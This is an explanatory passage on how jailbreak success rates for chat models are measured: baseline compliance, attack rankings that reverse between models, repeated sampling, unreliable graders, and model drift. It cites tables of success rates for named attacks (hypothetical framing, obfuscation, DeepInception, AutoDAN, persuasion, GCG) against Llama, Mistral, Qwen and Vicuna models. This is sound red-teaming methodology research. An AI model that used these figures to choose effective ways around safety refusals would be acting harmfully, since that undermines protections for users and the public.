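Baseline compliance can vary widely within one model family. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) put harmful questions to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 chat models. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, refused 55.6% of them (44.4% compliance), and the largest they tested, with 14 billion, refused 98.1% (1.9% compliance).

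The table shows how this would affect two invented attacks (own arithmetic).

| Attack | Conditional success rate | Raw rate, 0.5B model | Raw rate, 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 44.4% | 1.9% |
| Weak | 10% | 50.0% | 11.7% |
| Stronger | 40% | 66.6% | 41.1% |

If one paper tested the weaker attack on the small model and another tested the stronger attack on the large model, the weaker attack would appear to lead by nine points.

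Howe and colleagues avoid this by counting successes only on questions that the model refused before the attack. Even so, the larger Qwen2.5 chat models were more robust. The paper shows the post-attack results only in a chart, where larger models did better both before and after the attack. They attribute the trend to safety training, which they think larger models learn from more efficiently.

They also fine-tuned models from Qwen2.5 and an older family, Pythia, as two-way classifiers. The table gives the lowest accuracy before attack for the smallest and largest models on four of the six tasks. In the last two tasks, the model chooses which of two conversations is more helpful or more harmless.

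| Task | Pythia, 7.6M | Pythia, 11.6B | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 98.0% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Film reviews | 86.1% | 95.5% | 95.0% | 96.5% |
| Helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% | 67.0% | 71.0% |
| Harmless | 59.4% | 68.8% | 66.8% | 71.0% |

In tests by Howe and colleagues, accuracy was a poor guide to robustness. On film reviews, the gradient-based attack GCG had a median success rate of almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model and under 20% against the largest. On spam, where accuracy was high at every size, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Mistakes on unaltered inputs can't explain either result, because the researchers attacked only inputs the model had classified correctly.

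As with image classifiers, two checkpoints with similar accuracy could differ greatly in robustness. On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, while accuracy on unmodified text usually stayed the same or improved.

### The order of attacks on different chat models

Several recent benchmarks include requests without an attack. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested five kinds of prompt on seven models with public weights. The table shows the share of responses that a grader (the system that decides whether an attack succeeded) judged fully or partly harmful. Each figure comes from 50 prompts.

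| Model | Direct request | Instruction override | Hypothetical framing | Obfuscation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 46% | 36% | 94% | 72% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4% | 6% | 82% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 8% | 66% | 62% |
| Gemma2-9B | 0% | 4% | 56% | 56% |
| Phi-4-14B | 0% | 0% | 32% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0% | 26% | 60% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 2% | 18% | 64% |

Mistral-7B shows the effect of a high baseline. Instruction override succeeded 28 times across all seven models, and 18 of those successes were on Mistral-7B (own calculation), but Mistral-7B complied even more often with direct requests. Each kind of prompt had a separate set of 50 prompts, so the direct-request rate is only an approximate baseline for the other kinds.

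Hypothetical framing was 22 points ahead of obfuscation on Llama-3.2-3B and 46 points behind it on Llama-3-8B. The baseline doesn't explain this reversal, because the models answered only 4% and 0% of direct requests. A paper that described its target only as "Llama 3" could have reported either attack as stronger. The two models differ in size as well as training, so the weights may not be the only cause.

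These results are provisional. The grader was Phi-4-14B, which was also one of the targets, and nobody had validated it against human labels. It rated only 7.1% of the responses to obfuscation fully harmful, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm than the grader had.

The order also changed in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), which compares eight attacks on three models using 50 requests. The table shows four of the attacks, which a larger Qwen3 model scored using written criteria.

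| Attack | Llama 2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Fictional scenario (DeepInception) | 30% | 32% | 50% |
| Genetic search (AutoDAN) | 0% | 64% | 46% |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 22% | 100% | 36% |
| Translation into low-resource languages | 2% | 6% | 0% |

DeepInception beat AutoDAN 15 successes to 0 on Llama 2 but lost 16 to 32 on Vicuna. Both gaps are larger than chance differences between requests would usually produce (own arithmetic), but Nguyen and colleagues ran the full experiment only once and claim no statistical significance. Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama model, so the two targets probably differ much more in training than in architecture.

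Vicuna's baseline compliance also affects which attack has the higher average. Across the three models, DeepInception's raw success rate is 37.3% and AutoDAN's is 36.7%, a difference of one success in 150. Correcting for baseline compliance puts AutoDAN ahead, 32.9% to 30.2% (own arithmetic). The correction reduces DeepInception's rate on Vicuna from 32% to 10.5%, because most of its successes there could have been on requests that Vicuna would have answered without the attack.

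That correction assumes that an attack never turns an answer into a refusal or a useless reply, which is less safe to assume for language models than for images. The translation attack succeeded on 6% of requests against Vicuna, but the model answered 24% without any attack. The formula would therefore give a negative conditional rate, so the rate would have to be counted directly.

Baseline compliance also depends on the requests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a benchmark by Chu and colleagues in which models answered 31% to 52% of 160 supposedly harmful requests without an attack. Llama 2-7B had the lowest rate, but its baseline on Nguyen and colleagues' requests was zero. Many of the 160 requests were harmless questions, such as how to use dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break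 OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. Researchers therefore can't use a baseline from one set of requests to correct results from another.

### Matching the number of attempts

An image classifier normally gives the same answer each time it sees the same image. A chat model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

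1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that Huang, Gupta and colleagues reported 89% success for an attack that drew 392 responses per request and 31% for GCG, which drew one. Those rates don't show which attack would do better with the same number of attempts.

A baseline of unmodified requests should get as many attempts as the attack it is compared with. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the unmodified requests from Chu and colleagues' benchmark to Llama 2-7B 50 times each, with a setting that made its responses unusually varied. The model answered 83% of the requests at least once. In the original benchmark, which also allowed about 50 attempts, the best attack reached 88% and most of the others were below 60%.

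Correcting that 88% with the single-attempt baseline of 31% gives a conditional rate of 82.6%, but using the 83% baseline gives only 29.4% (own arithmetic). The comparison is rough because the two groups used different graders, but it suggests that much of the apparent success came from asking repeatedly.

Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect at an ordinary sampling setting. Llama 2 answered none of their 50 requests when they made each request once. When they made each request 100 times, the grader counted at least one success for half of the requests. In an informal manual check, the figure was about 42%.

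The number of attempts each attack is allowed can reverse their ranking on a single model. Against Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request led DeepInception by 64% to 32% when it could use up to 25 responses and DeepInception could use one. When each could use at most five, DeepInception led by 66% to 16%. The second test also allowed the rewriting attack fewer separate searches, so the response limit may not explain the whole change.

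### When the grader is also a model

In image classification, a program can check whether an attack succeeded by comparing the predicted class with the correct label. Judging whether a chat response is harmful is more subjective, and researchers often use another language model to decide. Simpler graders search for phrases such as "I cannot help" and count any response without one as a successful attack.

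Chouldechova and colleagues show how grading errors affect the reported rate. If an attack's true success rate is α, the grader recognises a share t of the real successes, and it wrongly accepts a share f of the failures, then on average

reported rate = t · α + f · (1 − α)

If the grader recognises every real success, t is 1 and the formula is the same as the one for the raw success rate, with f in place of clean error. Unlike clean error, f can vary between attacks on the same checkpoint and inputs, because the attacks produce different kinds of response. A grader can therefore reverse the ranking of two attacks even when everything else is equal.

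Translation is an extreme case of an attack whose rank depends on the grader. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, it ranked first of eight attacks when the grader checked only for refusal phrases, with a success rate of 96.0%, and last under the Qwen3 grader, with 2.7%. Of the 50 final responses from Vicuna that they reviewed, 31 only translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor answering it.

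Attacks that draw many responses give a grader more chances to make a mistake. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human labellers checked 6,642 responses that an automated grader had marked as harmful, and agreed on 1,437, about 22% (own arithmetic). In one comparison, an attack that can draw up to 10,000 responses per request had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged responses that were really harmful.

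The same study reports that four other graders were little better than chance. This probably overstates how poorly they would do in a typical evaluation, because the labelled set left out every response that the first grader had judged safe, including most of the obvious refusals. The omission also means that the set can't be used to count the successful attacks that the first grader missed.

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight graders to the same 2,080 responses, including the easy cases, from two attacks on two Llama models. For GCG, all eight agreed on 928 of 1,040 responses (own arithmetic). Every grader also ranked GCG far below the other attack, which disables refusals inside the model. But the gap ranged from 58 to 91 points across graders, so this shows only that graders tend to agree on the ranking when one attack is much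 stronger.

The classifier from the HarmBench benchmark and OpenAI's moderation tool ranked Llama-2 and Llama-3 in opposite order of vulnerability to the GCG attack. The classifier gave success rates of 4.4% on Llama-2 and 1.9% on Llama-3, while the moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. One person's labels gave 4.2% and 5.0%, which is no clear difference. The classifier missed many of Llama-3's answers to requests for misinformation, and the moderation tool flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or other weapons.

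The way a grader handles punctuation can create a difference between checkpoints. Niloy and Rahaman's phrase-matching grader gave attack success rates of 16.8% on Llama-3-8B and 40.8% on Llama-3.1-8B, but their model-based grader gave 17.2% and 18.4%. The phrase list recognised only straight apostrophes, so at least 49 of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals, written with curly ones, were counted as successes. Counting those 49 as refusals lowers its rate to 21.2% (own arithmetic).

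A grader's instructions and cutoff also affect an attack's measured success. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025) reports that the HarmBench grader's results for one attack's saved responses changed by 71 to 87 points depending on whether the grader was given the original request or the attacker's version. Wan and colleagues found that one five-point scale gave a success rate of 4.6% when scores of three or more counted as successes and 1.3% when only a five did. Of the 76 papers they reviewed, 23 did not define harmfulness.

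### Models that change after the test

A downloaded language model can stay fixed, like an image checkpoint, but a model accessed through a company's servers may change. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out proprietary models partly because companies often update or withdraw them without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce.

Changes between model versions go in different directions. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites a comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that found both improvements and declines across seven types of task. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more. Fewer refusals don't necessarily mean more harmful answers, but they could change the baseline for every attack. On a hosted platform, a change may come from filters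 or other software around the model rather than from its weights.

Some model families are more stable. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal and compliance varied less within model families than between them, and that harmful compliance stayed below 0.12% from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B on one test set. But a stable baseline doesn't guarantee a stable ranking of attacks. Niloy and Rahaman's three Llama models all answered few direct requests, yet the success rate of hypothetical framing ranged from 18% to 82% across them.

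Attack results can change even when the model's weights stay the same. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) tested the effect of changing only the date in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. Of 786 successful jailbreaks that could be reproduced exactly, a single plausible change of date caused up to 32% to fail. Across plausible dates, 58% to 93% of DeepInception's successes survived, compared with 81% to 93% for another attack, ReNeLLM.

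The experiment followed only attacks that had already succeeded, so it could count those that stopped working but not failed attempts that would have worked on another date. It therefore doesn't show that the overall success rate falls or that the ranking of attacks changes. But a researcher who compares a new attack with saved successes from an older one could mistake the older attack's losses for an advantage of the new one. Running both attacks afresh with the same date and model version avoids this problem.
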